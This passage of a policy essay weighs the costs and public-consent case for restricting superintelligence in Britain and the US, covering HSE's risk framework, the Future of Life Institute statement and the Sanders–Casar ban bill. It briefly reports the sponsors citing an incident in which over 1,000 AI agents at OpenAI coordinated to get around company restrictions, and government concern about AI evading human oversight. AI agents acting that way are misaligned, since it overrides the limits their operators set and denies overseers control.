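The Commons committee cites estimates by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise the UK's yearly productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over the next decade. It equates the upper figure to £38 billion of additional output each year, which implies about £12 billion for the lower one. Restrictions could also lead to deaths, for example by delaying new medicines. HSE recognises this kind of trade-off, noting that electricity kills some people every year but saves many more.

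These estimates are for AI in general. A ban on superintelligence alone would still let hospitals and businesses use existing systems, so the country would lose only part of the benefit in the next decade. Nobody knows how much more superintelligence might add. The committee also argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, in which case good regulation could increase the benefits. That is plausible, although many people who worry about AI already use it every week.

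The cost is harder to justify if Britain acts alone, because companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. If the yearly risk really is 1 in 1,000 and a ban on British development would remove one-fiftieth of it, the ban would be worth about £3.2 billion a year by the earlier method. It would fail the test if it cost £10 billion a year in lost output. An international agreement that removed half of the risk would be worth about £79 billion a year to Britain and would easily pass, so the same public concern could support a treaty but not a national ban.

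HSE accepted in 2001 that some new risks, such as those from releasing genetically modified organisms, clearly needed international action. Narayan says the same of AI, which the government has made a central focus of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The British participants in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese participants preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. No international agreement would achieve much without China and the US.

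### "Strong public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable, and until it had "strong public buy-in". The institute complained in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that companies were pursuing the technology without broad public consent. More than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from both left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

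The statement gives the public a stronger role than HSE's framework does. The table compares the two, assuming HSE's approach would apply to superintelligence.

| Do scientists agree it is safe? | Does the public accept it? | Under the statement | Under HSE's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The prohibition can end | Go ahead with proper controls |
| Yes | No | The prohibition stays | Consider a ban if nobody can allay the concern |
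| No | Yes | The prohibition stays | Take strict precautions, and consider a ban if the benefits cannot justify the risk |
| No | No | The prohibition stays | Consider a ban on either ground |

Under the statement, supporters of superintelligence have to win the public over, whereas under HSE's approach a regulator has to decide that public concern is serious enough to justify stopping them. The statement's approach is easier to defend when a mistake could be irreversible and nobody can opt out.

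But the statement does not define "strong" or specify which public it means. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' polling found 64 per cent agreement with the statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo. It is unclear whether 64 per cent support for building superintelligence would count as strong buy-in. The promise of local support for shale gas had the same flaw, but superintelligence would affect the whole world. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even a unanimous vote in the United States would exclude almost everyone affected.

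A short statement for a broad coalition can reasonably leave such details to a later law. The organisers wanted the signatures to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that each could see that others agreed. This can help people who have kept quiet for fear of looking foolish. The number of signatures does not measure public opinion, because the signatories chose themselves.

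### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A board of experts would advise the agency, but the summary includes no test of public consent.

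The sponsors of a US bill to ban artificial superintelligence rely mainly on evidence of danger. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI worked together to get around the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. The sponsors also accuse AI companies of failing to back up promises to stop development if they could not make it safe. Sanders adds an argument about consent, that people, not "Big Tech oligarchs", must determine humanity's future. A vote in Congress would be a better test of Americans' consent than a petition, but it would not settle the matter for anyone else.

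One objection to the bill, raised in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is that it bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This would not be a defect under British safety law. HSE wrote that its inspectors would not license a Chernobyl-type reactor in Great Britain because, under certain conditions, the design could lead to a runaway nuclear reaction.

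Reason has a stronger argument about the bill's scope. The ban covers any system with at least one of six listed "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say that current models can automate such research, so by their account the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The bill also defines superintelligence broadly, to include systems that match human performance across a wide range of tasks, without specifying whether that means the performance of an average person or an expert.

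This weakens any argument for the bill based on public concern. Someone who fears a superintelligence that nobody can control has not necessarily asked the government to ban the system they use at work. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. That bill would address the fear of losing control more directly, provided that Congress defined recursive self-improvement, which the current bill does not. Cappelletti reported in September that the original bill was unlikely to pass. A main argument against sweeping restrictions was that China would carry on while the United States slowed down. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union.

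### Asking the public where to set the limit

The UK has not defined which harms from AI are acceptable or how much risk is too much, which is the first gap on the Commons committee's list. Kieslich and colleagues argue that companies and experts should not settle this between them. Estimating how likely and severe a harm is can be largely technical, but deciding how much of it to accept in return for a benefit depends on values. EU rules leave much of the assessment to the companies, which have an interest in the answer, and do not require them to consult the public.

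Kieslich and colleagues' study dealt with legal advice and settling disputes, which most people can imagine needing. Setting a limit for the risk of catastrophe is harder. A panel of citizens could choose between a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 and one of 1 in a million, but the Newcastle experiments showed that people easily make odd choices when probabilities are small. And no one could check whether a new model met the limit.

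A panel could more usefully consider questions that do not depend on a probability. Should a developer have to prove that a system is safe, or should the government have to prove that it is dangerous? What should an independent tester see before a release? Which AI abilities, if any, should companies need Parliament's approval to develop? How long a delay in new medicines would be worthwhile? Members would need time to question experts who disagree. The panel's answers would not bind Parliament, but they would be better evidence of considered opinion than a poll.

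Lundgren and Tallberg add the practical argument that people are more likely to comply with rules that reflect their preferences. This probably matters less for advanced AI than for taxes or speed limits, because only a few companies would have to comply. Their point that such rules also help to sustain trust is more relevant, because people cannot check advanced AI for themselves.

### Who could act in Britain

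HSE can deal with AI only as part of its general responsibility for safety at work. An employer who lets AI control a crane or a chemical process has the same duties under the 1974 Act as any other employer. The Act's wording might also cover a British company whose research endangers the public, since the courts read "risks" as the possibility of danger, but this is an inference that HSE would probably be reluctant to test. HSE tries not to duplicate the work of other authorities, and it would probably leave the larger decision about AI to Parliament, as with nuclear power. The Act would be little use against a company that develops its models in California.

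The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, has the expertise that HSE lacks but is not a regulator. It tests advanced models with the voluntary cooperation of their developers, so it cannot demand to see a model before release or block its release. In his October speech, Narayan recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. The institute, by contrast, has more than 100 technical experts but no law to enforce. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

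In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. It recommended several measures, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which would resemble the general duties in the 1974 Act.

Ministers have begun to seek some powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October, the Cabinet Office announced that the government would explore strengthening the Bill to protect essential services, such as hospitals, from risks that include AI evading human oversight (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The government would also consider how companies should report serious incidents and near misses. Later that month, Smith reported that the government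 had tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). The clause could be difficult to enforce abroad, although companies that want to do business in Britain would have a reason to cooperate.

Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how strict AI rules should be and which risks they should address. Narayan has promised to legislate "wherever necessary", which is as open-ended as HSE's statement that a concern may require "more".

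For now, only ministers and Parliament could restrict advanced AI because of societal concern. HSE's role is too narrow, and the AI Security Institute can only advise. If Parliament gives ministers or a new regulator the power to halt a model, it should specify whether public concern can be a reason to use that power and how they must show that the concern exists. Otherwise, a company could argue in court that Parliament had granted the power to protect hospitals and power stations from attack, not to reassure the public.
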